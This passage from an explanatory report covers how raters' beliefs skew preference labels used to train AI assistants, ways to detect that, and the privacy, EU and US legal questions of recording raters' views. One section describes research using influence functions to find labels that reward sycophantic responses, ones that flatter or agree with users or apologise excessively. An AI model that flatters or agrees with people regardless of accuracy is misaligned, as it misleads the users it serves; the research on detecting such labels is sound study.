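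Jakobsen and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes and found that with fewer than 19 raters per statement, the raters' average prediction was closer to the whole group's average rating than the average of their own ratings was. When all the raters came from one party, this advantage lasted up to about 40 raters. Preference datasets rarely have that many raters per pair. In the larger experiment, offering half the participants a bonus for accurate predictions made no noteworthy difference, so a developer could probably skip the bonus.

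In a preference task, a rater would choose between A and B, then estimate what percentage of a described group would prefer A. If the group is half believers and half non-believers, the perfect estimate in the running example is 60%, not the neutral rater's 62%. On a settled fact, a perfect estimate could be an accurate prediction of a popular misconception. Deciding whether something counts as an argument is also easier to separate from one's politics than deciding which of two answers is better. Jakobsen and colleagues did not train a model on the predictions.

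### Tracing bad labels with influence functions

Influence functions work on individual labels and ignore who gave them. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them to look for labels that favour sycophantic responses. They started with a small set of trusted labels and asked, for every other label, whether giving it more weight would make a reward model worse at predicting the trusted ones. The score is

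−vᵀH⁻¹t

Here t is the gradient for the label under test, or how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on that label. The gradient v is the same measure for the trusted set. H is the curvature of the training error, and its inverse is used to estimate how the model would change if a label had more weight in training. A positive score means the label increases the error on the trusted set.

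Min and colleagues added a bias toward sycophancy to 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf. They had two AI models score how sycophantic each response was, then reversed 4.17% of all the labels, choosing from pairs where raters had preferred the slightly less sycophantic response. Their trusted set contained 171 pairs in which the chosen response was the less sycophantic one. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unchanged label 71% of the time. The figure was about 60% for other methods based on a score, and guessing would give 50%.

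This result is better than the alternatives but too weak to justify deleting labels automatically. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the 750 labels with the highest scores would include only about 110 of the 626 planted errors. The test was also easier than a real search, because the same AI scores defined both the planted errors and the trusted set.

The researchers also tried the method on the original labels, with no planted errors. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, rejudged pairs without seeing the earlier labels. These raters disagreed with 55 of the 100 labels with the highest influence scores and with 33 of 100 random ones. The method therefore found labels that other people dispute, though disagreement is also common among random labels in this dataset.

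None of this shows that raters' beliefs caused the labels. Min and colleagues count a response as sycophantic if it agrees with the user or flatters them, and some of the labels they found favored excessive apologies. To search for belief effects, a developer would need trusted labels on disputed claims. The developer could write these labels for settled facts. On value questions, however, they would reflect the developer's own opinion of which answer is better, and the method would flag raters' choices that conflict with that opinion.

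The trusted set also has to resemble the data. In a similar test for labels that favoured longer answers, switching to trusted pairs from another dataset lowered the method's success rate from 80% to 62%. A trusted set about vaccines may therefore be of little use for labels on the minimum wage.

### What each method can identify

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich-McKelvey scaling | Three or more responses that each rater places on a scale | Each response's stance and each rater's use of the scale |
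| Bollen and Paxton's model | Several ratings of each response by the same rater | Each rater's systematic leanings, compared with other raters' |
| Shared matched pairs | About 20 extra labels per rater and topic | Which side each rater tends to choose |
| Community Notes formula | Many raters who judge the same responses | The main division among raters |
| Predictions of others | One extra answer per pair | The average choice of a described group |
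| Influence functions | Trusted labels on similar prompts | Which labels conflict with the trusted ones |
| Recorded beliefs | One question per disputed claim | How labels differ with belief about that claim |

A developer can easily infer a rater's belief from many labels on one claim, but not from a few. Suppose half the raters believe the claim, the pairs are like the running example, and the developer already knows how often each group chooses the supporting response. It could then guess a rater's belief correctly 70% of the time from one label, and 91% of the time from ten labels on different pairs about the claim. Recorded beliefs would be about as accurate as the ten-label guess if one rater in ten misreported theirs.

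Few raters will supply ten such labels. If one comparison in fifty concerns a disputed claim, the median rater in Community Alignment would supply one or two labels, and two labels from the same rater would rarely concern the same claim. A developer could pool labels from different topics, but would then be estimating something like general ideology, which predicted views on some issues poorly in PARETO.

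The developer also has to infer beliefs from one set of labels and estimate their effect using a different set. If the developer sorted raters by a single label and then examined that same label, all the "believers" would have chosen A and all the "non-believers" B, whatever they actually believed. Asking raters to state their beliefs beforehand avoids this problem, and the developer can use those beliefs starting with each rater's first label.

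### Cost

Methods that use existing labels require no time from raters. The Community Notes formula needs modest computing, and Min and colleagues processed 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours. Their method still needs trusted labels, though, and at $10 each, 171 labels would cost $1,710 per topic. That is more than the $290 to $930 in wages for an eight-second belief question on every disputed comparison in Community Alignment. Min and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 100 trusted labels for sycophancy, so a smaller set might be enough.

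At a dollar per label, having each of Community Alignment's 3,603 raters label 20 shared pairs would cost about $72,000, compared with at most $10,800 for a two-minute survey of their beliefs. The labels would have some value for training, but much less than the same number of labels on new pairs. Asking raters for predictions takes about as long as asking for their beliefs, so it would cost about the same.

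Inference may be the only choice for old datasets, but researchers building new ones can ask raters a short question on the disputed pairs, which costs less than most of the alternatives and measures the belief more directly.

### Is an inferred leaning less sensitive?

A company might prefer to infer raters' leanings so that it doesn't have to record their stated views on subjects such as abortion. But if ten labels reveal a belief with 91% accuracy, storing the inferred belief exposes the rater almost as much as storing a stated one. EU law can also protect an inferred political opinion as strictly as a disclosed one.

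In some ways, inferring raters' beliefs is worse for them than asking. Raters can decline to answer a question about abortion, or choose "don't know", but they can't decline an inference they haven't heard about. They may also be recorded as holding a view they don't. For example, a rater who likes answers with official statistics could look like a supporter of the government.

The risk to raters' privacy depends on what the company stores. Influence functions can be computed without knowing which rater gave a label, so they work on datasets such as hh-rlhf that contain no rater identifiers. A rater's predictions of other people's choices reveal less about the rater than their own choices do, but a company that stores both can see when a rater expects to be in the minority. X publishes the votes behind Community Notes under pseudonyms so that outsiders can check the algorithm, but anyone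 can also use those votes to estimate each contributor's viewpoint.

A developer that only wants fairer scores for its responses can delete either inferred viewpoints or stated beliefs once it has calculated those scores. This precaution therefore isn't a reason to infer raters' viewpoints rather than ask about their beliefs.

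## Privacy costs and protections

Recording raters' beliefs can harm them in two main ways. Someone they work for may learn their politics or religion, or a stranger may identify them from a published dataset. Developers can reduce both risks, but most protections make it harder to estimate how raters' beliefs affect their ratings.

### Employers and clients

Most paid raters work for a data vendor, which knows their names and decides who gets the next contract. If a manager there can see a rater's answer about abortion, the rater could lose work over it and have trouble proving why.

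Raters can lose work over their recorded beliefs even if no manager is hostile to them. A developer that finds too many raters who believe a claim may ask the vendor for a more even mix, and the vendor may then give some of those raters less work. If the claim concerns a settled fact, a manager might take a rater's mistaken belief as a sign of careless work and drop the rater without checking any labels.

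The harm also depends on where raters live. An opinion about religion or the government that is unremarkable in one country can be dangerous to reveal in another. Once a company has stored the answers, hackers can steal them and a court or government can demand them.

### Finding a rater in a public file

A few details quickly narrow a search among the 3,603 raters in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The table uses the dataset's five countries and seven political affiliations, and assumes two genders, five age bands and five ethnic groups per country, with raters spread evenly.

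| Details known about the rater | Combinations | Average raters per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 5 | 721 |
| Country and gender | 10 | 360 |
| Country, gender and age band | 50 | 72 |
| All of these and ethnicity | 250 | 14 |
| All of these and political affiliation | 1,750 | 2 |

A colleague who knows every recorded trait of a rater except their politics could narrow the rater's row to about 14 candidates. If all 14 have the same affiliation, the colleague learns it without finding the right row. A colleague who also knows the rater's politics would have about two candidates, and could then read that person's choices on every other subject. If raters were distributed at random, with every combination of traits equally likely, 13% would have a combination no one else shares. Adding four levels of education would raise that to 60%. Real raters are not spread evenly, so people with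 common combinations are safer than these figures suggest and members of small minorities are more exposed.

A rater whose recorded traits are unique in the dataset can still be hard to identify. The file may contain only one Italian woman in her thirties, but millions of people fit that description, so finding her requires knowing that she worked on the project or having another clue. Her colleagues and the vendor's staff already know she worked on it, so they pose a greater risk to her privacy than most strangers do.

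Raters' own writing can also give clues to their identity. Zhang and colleagues report that raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. At that rate, a rater who made the median 67 comparisons would have written about 30 explanations, as well as around 40 prompts. A prompt can mention an employer, an illness or a child's school.

In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of postal code, gender and date of birth. In 2019, Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. These figures overstate the re-identification risk from Community Alignment's demographics alone, because an age band and a country reveal much less than a date of birth and a postal code.

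A person's choices can also identify them. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight film ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in a dataset Netflix had released. They then matched a few subscribers to public reviews on another site. A rater's labels may be just as distinctive, but few raters publish their labels elsewhere, so an attacker would usually have nothing to match them with.

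Raters' writing is easier to match to a person, because people also write elsewhere under their own names. In 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous online accounts to the people behind them. At best, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the links they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The study used online posts, not preference data, but anyone could use the same tools on raters' prompts and explanations. A developer that publishes raters' beliefs should therefore leave out the free text or put it in a separate file without rater codes.

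### Political opinions under EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies established in the EU wherever their raters live, and some companies elsewhere that handle data about people in the EU. Article 9 prohibits using personal data that reveal political opinions or "religious or philosophical beliefs", along with data on health, ethnicity and some other subjects, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

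Wanting a better assistant is not an exception. The exceptions most relevant to raters' beliefs are:

- The person has explicitly consented to the use for a specified purpose.
- The use is necessary for a substantial public interest, on the basis of an EU or national law that includes safeguards.
- The use is necessary for scientific research or statistics, again on the basis of such a law.

A university that studies belief effects may be able to use the research exception. A company that corrects its own product has a weaker claim to it. Both need a law that supports their use of the exception.

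Some belief questions fall outside Article 9, such as whether the sun looks yellow from space, because the answer is not a political opinion. An answer about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual estimate, but it may reveal the rater's politics.

The EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of such indirect evidence in a 2022 judgment, available on the legal database BAILII. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, so readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the declarations counted as processing special category data.

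The ruling was about sexual orientation, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to political opinions. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The court accepted that "revealing" includes information that someone can deduce. Whether "concerning" does too was a harder question, but the court decided that excluding indirect evidence would undermine the protection in either case.

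A developer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by inferring beliefs instead of asking about them. Ordinary labels may also fall under Article 9, since in the running example ten labels on the same claim are enough to infer a rater's belief with 91% accuracy. The court did not say how accurate an inference must be to count as revealing a belief, so it is unclear how many labels it would take.

The court also noted that anyone on the internet could read the declarations, and that Lithuania had apparently not examined whether a smaller audience would have served the same purpose. A developer that wants to publish raters' beliefs should expect to be asked whether sharing them with fewer people would be enough.

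### Consent from people who need the work

Explicit consent, which seems the simplest exception, must be freely given. The GDPR's explanatory text, in DPO Centre's *Recital 43*, rules out consent as a legal ground where there is "a clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation. It also presumes that consent is not freely given if a contract is conditional on that consent but could be carried out without it. This presumption would apply to a vendor that makes answering a belief question a condition of the job, because raters can compare two responses without disclosing their beliefs.

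Making the question about prior beliefs optional helps, but may not be enough. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together EU data protection authorities until 2018, concluded that employees can seldom freely give, refuse or withdraw consent because they depend on their employer. Its opinion covers freelance work as well as formal employment. A rater who hopes for another contract may answer an optional question because refusing seems risky.

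The problem is smaller for someone who does a single 20-minute task on a research platform, where no future work depends on the answer. It is largest for raters on long contracts, who are also the easiest to question in a separate session days before they label.

### The AI Act's exception for bias

EU law also allows some use of special category data to find and correct bias in AI. The original AI Act limited this permission to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

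The final wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which adds Article 4a to the AI Act. The article's second paragraph allows "providers and deployers of other AI systems and models" to use special category data exceptionally, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It does not require anyone to look for bias. The explanatory text describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, which links the permission to the matching exception in Article 9 of the GDPR.

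The paragraph very probably covers general-purpose models, the kind behind AI assistants, although it does not mention them. *Osborne Clarke's Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, a marked-up copy of the amended act, defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. If "models" excluded general-purpose ones, it would be unclear who counted as a provider of a model.

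It is less certain whether the permission covers their training data. Article 4a does not name a stage of development, and correcting a bias often means changing the training. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, which is when most preference training takes place. A regulator could conclude that the permission doesn't apply then either. Developers could then use the data only after releasing a biased model, which seems an unlikely aim for a law about preventing harm. A developer can reasonably argue that the permission covers training data, but the point isn't settled.

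The type of bias may be a bigger obstacle. Bad advice about vaccines has a clear link to health, but if raters' beliefs lead an assistant to argue one side of the minimum wage debate, the developer would have to explain which right this harms. The explanatory text's example, a tool that unfairly keeps some groups from getting public permits, is very different from a slanted paragraph about wages.

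A developer that does qualify has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art and includes pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
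- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Under the first condition, a developer should try methods that don't record beliefs, or test existing public data, before asking its own raters. The fourth condition rules out publishing the beliefs under this permission. On a strict reading, it may also prevent a vendor from collecting the answers and passing them to the developer.

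National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of sensitive data remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards.

The EU may also change the GDPR itself. On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position includes new safeguards meant to allow sensitive data in AI training. It also keeps the current definition of personal data, which the European Commission had wanted to narrow. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes another proposed article, which would let developers use personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". None of this is law, and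 the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027.

### Workers' politics in the United States

US federal law protects raters from religious discrimination more than from political discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating based on religion. No general federal law prohibits private employers from discriminating based on political opinions, and the First Amendment restricts only the government.

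State laws fill part of the gap. California bars employers from controlling or directing their employees' political activities. New York protects certain activities outside work, such as campaigning or running for office. The District of Columbia bans discrimination based on political affiliation, which it defines in terms of political parties. In 2012, the law professor Eugene Volokh estimated that about half of Americans lived in places that protected some speech or political activity from retaliation by private employers.

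These laws fit belief questions poorly. Answering a question about whether the death penalty deters murder is not campaigning or joining a party. Many raters are independent contractors, whom Title VII and many state employment laws don't cover. California's consumer privacy law does cover workers' data, but it lists religious beliefs as sensitive information and not political opinions.

These laws could also restrict a well-meaning developer. Hiring more conservatives or turning away liberals to balance a pool means choosing workers by their politics. A safer way to balance the pool is to invite everyone and then weight the labels.

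Because the rules vary so much between states, a developer can write its own protections into raters' contracts. It can promise that nobody who assigns, pays for or reviews work will see raters' answers about their beliefs, and that neither the answers nor a refusal to give them will affect future work. The contract should also bind the vendor, which makes most of the decisions about assignments, pay and review. Raters could then enforce these promises in any state.

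### Asking and storing less

Raters should be able to skip any belief question with one click and no loss of pay. "Prefer not to say" has to be a separate option from "don't know", because it reveals less about the rater and analysts will treat it differently. If managers can see who skipped a question, answering it is not really voluntary.

An independent survey firm or university can ask the questions instead. Raters have less reason to fear an organisation that doesn't control their work, so their consent is more likely to be freely given. Survey firms already run similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues had YouGov, a polling company, recruit 15,000 people in five countries to choose among AI responses for a study separate from their dataset. The developer could send the firm each rater's labels on disputed claims under a random code. The firm would match the labels with the rater's beliefs,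 estimate how beliefs affect labels and return only the result. This arrangement would need consent or the research exception as its legal basis, because Article 4a bars access by other parties.

Coarser categories also make raters harder to identify. If Community Alignment had three political categories instead of seven, the average number of raters per combination would rise from 2 to about 5. Without ethnicity, it would rise to 10. The developer can also record a belief as "believes", "undecided" or "rejects" instead of on a scale from 0 to 100, which keeps undecided raters separate but loses differences in confidence. Coarser categories don't protect raters when everyone in a group gave the same answer, so the developer should check for this as well as for small groups.

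Storing the data under separate codes keeps any one person from seeing everything. The vendor holds names and payment details, the developer holds labels under one set of codes, and a third file holds beliefs under another. A small, well-guarded table links the two sets of codes. Someone who steals the belief file alone gets a list of opinions without names. The developer can add later answers to a rater's record, as the PRISM researchers did, until the linking table is destroyed.

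Training requires less information about raters than estimating the effect of their beliefs does. Bias-Adjusted DPO needs rater codes only if it gives each rater a separate bias term, and Ferrara and colleagues note that it can also include a term for each known group. A developer could use rater codes to estimate the belief effect, then replace each code with "believer", "undecided" or "non-believer" before training.

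Restricting access, as V-Dem does with its experts' questionnaire answers, works best for data that outsiders may need to check. A developer can ask researchers to apply, sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and analyse the data on a secure computer without downloading them.

Deleting individual answers after estimation protects raters from later thefts, court orders and changes of ownership. But it prevents anyone from finding a mistake in the analysis or testing a new correction. Before deleting the answers, the developer should save the exact questions, the analysis code, and the number of believers and non-believers who chose each response.

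### Randomised response

Raters can also protect themselves before anyone records their answer. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, in which chance sometimes changes what a person reports. In one version, the rater flips two coins in private. If both are heads, the rater reports the opposite of what they believe. Otherwise, they report the truth. Each report has a 0.75 probability of being true, and the rater can always deny that it reflects their belief.

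In the running example, 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer response A. If the raters are evenly split, three-quarters of those who report believing the claim do believe it, and a quarter do not. The shares that prefer A are:

Reported believers: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Reported non-believers: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. The developer can correct for this because the coins reverse one report in four on average, which multiplies the true gap by 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. Dividing 20 by 0.5 recovers the 40 points.

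This shortcut works only for an even split. Suppose instead that 300 of 400 raters are believers. On average, 250 people will report belief, 190 of whom prefer A (76%), and 150 will report disbelief, 90 of whom prefer A (60%). Dividing the 16-point gap by 0.5 gives 32, which is too small. The developer has to recover the counts first:

Believers: (250 − 0.25 × 400) / 0.5 = 300

Believers who prefer A: (0.75 × 190 − 0.25 × 90) / 0.5 = 240

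Of the 280 raters who chose A, 240 are among the 300 believers, a share of 80%. The other 40 are among the 100 non-believers, a share of 40%. The developer can recover both shares without learning what any one person believes.

Randomised response makes the estimated gap less precise. With 100 believers and 100 non-believers, the standard error of the 40-point gap is 6.3 points if raters answer directly and 13.6 points with randomised response. Randomisation shrinks the observed gap to 20 points and slightly increases its standard error, and dividing by 0.5 to recover the 40-point gap then doubles that error. To get back to 6.3 points, the developer needs 4.6 times as many raters, or 920 instead of 200. At a dollar per label, this adds $720 for one pair.

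The usual measure of this protection is differential privacy. Its parameter, ε (epsilon), limits how much any report can change the odds of one belief against another, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A believer reports belief with probability 0.75 and a non-believer with probability 0.25, so a report of belief multiplies the odds that the rater believes the claim by 3. Here ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

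| Chance of a true report | ε | Observed gap | Raters needed, compared with direct answers | Confidence of an observer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 32 points | 1.7 times | 90% |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 20 points | 4.6 times | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 points | 30 times | 60% |

A chance of 0.75 is a sensible compromise for a large project, because few developers could afford the raters needed at 0.6, and at 0.9 a manager who sees a report would still be fairly sure of the rater's view.

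The method also works with three options, which keeps a category for undecided raters. If raters report the truth with probability 0.6 and each of the other two answers with probability 0.2, the ratio is again 3 and ε is again 1.1.

Randomised answers protect a rater less as they accumulate. If a rater flips new coins each time they answer the same question, five reports that they believe a claim multiply the odds that they do by 3⁵, or 243. A rater should therefore flip once per claim and keep the result, but then the developer can't test the question's reliability by repeating it. Answers to different questions can also reveal a rater's views when combined. If someone takes their party's side on ten issues, an observer who follows the majority of their ten randomised reports will identify the party about 95% of the time.

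Labels add more evidence about a rater's belief, because they are not randomised. In the running example, a label for A doubles the odds that the rater is a believer. Together with a report of belief, it multiplies the odds by 6, which raises an observer's estimate from 50% to 86%. Randomised response is most useful when each rater labels only one or two pairs on a claim and nobody can link the rater's labels across subjects.

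Randomised response also depends on raters following the instructions, and someone who distrusts the method may give the safe answer whatever the coins show. Some evidence suggests that it still helps. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion, and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure, while randomised response was among the methods with the least bias. Those participants answered a single survey, so it is less certain that raters would keep flipping coins carefully through months of work.

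### Releasing only estimates

A developer concerned about outsiders rather than its own staff can keep the true answers and publish only the belief effect for each claim. Estimates based on many people reveal little about any one of them, but results from small groups can expose individual answers. If a developer reports that all five believers preferred A, anyone who knows that a particular person was one of the five learns that person's label. Publishing results before and after a single rater joins can also reveal that rater's answers.

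Adding noise to the published counts prevents this. Each pair has four counts: believers who chose A, believers who chose B, and the same two for non-believers. Changing one rater's recorded belief lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. For an ε of 1.1, the developer can add random noise to each count from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

With 100 raters on each side, this noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 for ordinary sampling error. Matching the precision of 200 raters without the noise would take about 234 raters, or 920 with randomised response at the same ε. With five raters on each side, the noise would obscure the result, so the developer should combine many pairs before publishing.

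Randomised response requires 4.6 times as many raters as adding noise to the published counts, because it doesn't rely on trusting the company. It protects raters even from the people who asked the questions, while noise in the published counts doesn't protect them from a manager who opens the original file. A developer can protect raters from their employer without recruiting that many by adding noise to the published counts and having an independent firm hold the original records.

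### Raters who refuse or hide their views

When a question is voluntary, some raters will refuse to answer it. If they refuse for reasons unrelated to their beliefs and labels, the developer loses only some precision. But raters with strong or unpopular views have the most to fear from answering, and they may be the ones whose beliefs affect their labels most.

Suppose half of the raters on each side hold their view strongly and half hold it mildly. Among believers, 90% of strong raters and 70% of mild raters prefer A. Among non-believers, 30% of strong raters and 50% of mild raters do. Overall, 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer A, as in the running example. If half of the strong raters on each side refuse to answer, the measured gap falls from 40 points to 33. If all of them refuse, it falls to 20.

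An analyst might check for this by comparing the labels of raters who refused with everyone else's. Here the comparison would show no difference, because 60% of the strong raters and 60% of the mild raters prefer A.

A more cautious approach is to calculate how far the refusals could move the result. Suppose 20 of 200 raters refuse, and 12 of those 20 preferred A. The remaining 90 believers and 90 non-believers show the usual 40-point gap. If the 12 were all believers and the other eight were all non-believers, the true gap would be 46 points. If the reverse were true, it would be 26. This calculation requires no assumptions about why people refused, and it shows that even a 10% refusal rate leaves considerable doubt about the size of the effect.

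Raters who misreport their beliefs are harder to notice. Random mistakes affect both sides, but people mainly hide unpopular beliefs. Suppose 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers prefer A. If 20 of 100 believers say they reject the claim and all 100 non-believers answer honestly, the recorded groups contain 80 and 120 people. The share that prefers A is still 80% among recorded believers but rises to 47% among recorded non-believers, so the gap appears to be 33 points instead of 40.

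Better privacy can reduce both refusals and lies, since raters who trust the arrangement have less reason for either. A developer can test this by randomly assigning some raters to answer the vendor and others to answer an independent firm. If more raters refuse to answer the vendor, or fewer admit an unpopular belief to it, fear of the employer is probably affecting the answers. The developer should keep the labels of raters who refuse, because discarding those labels would remove people with strong views from the assistant's training data.
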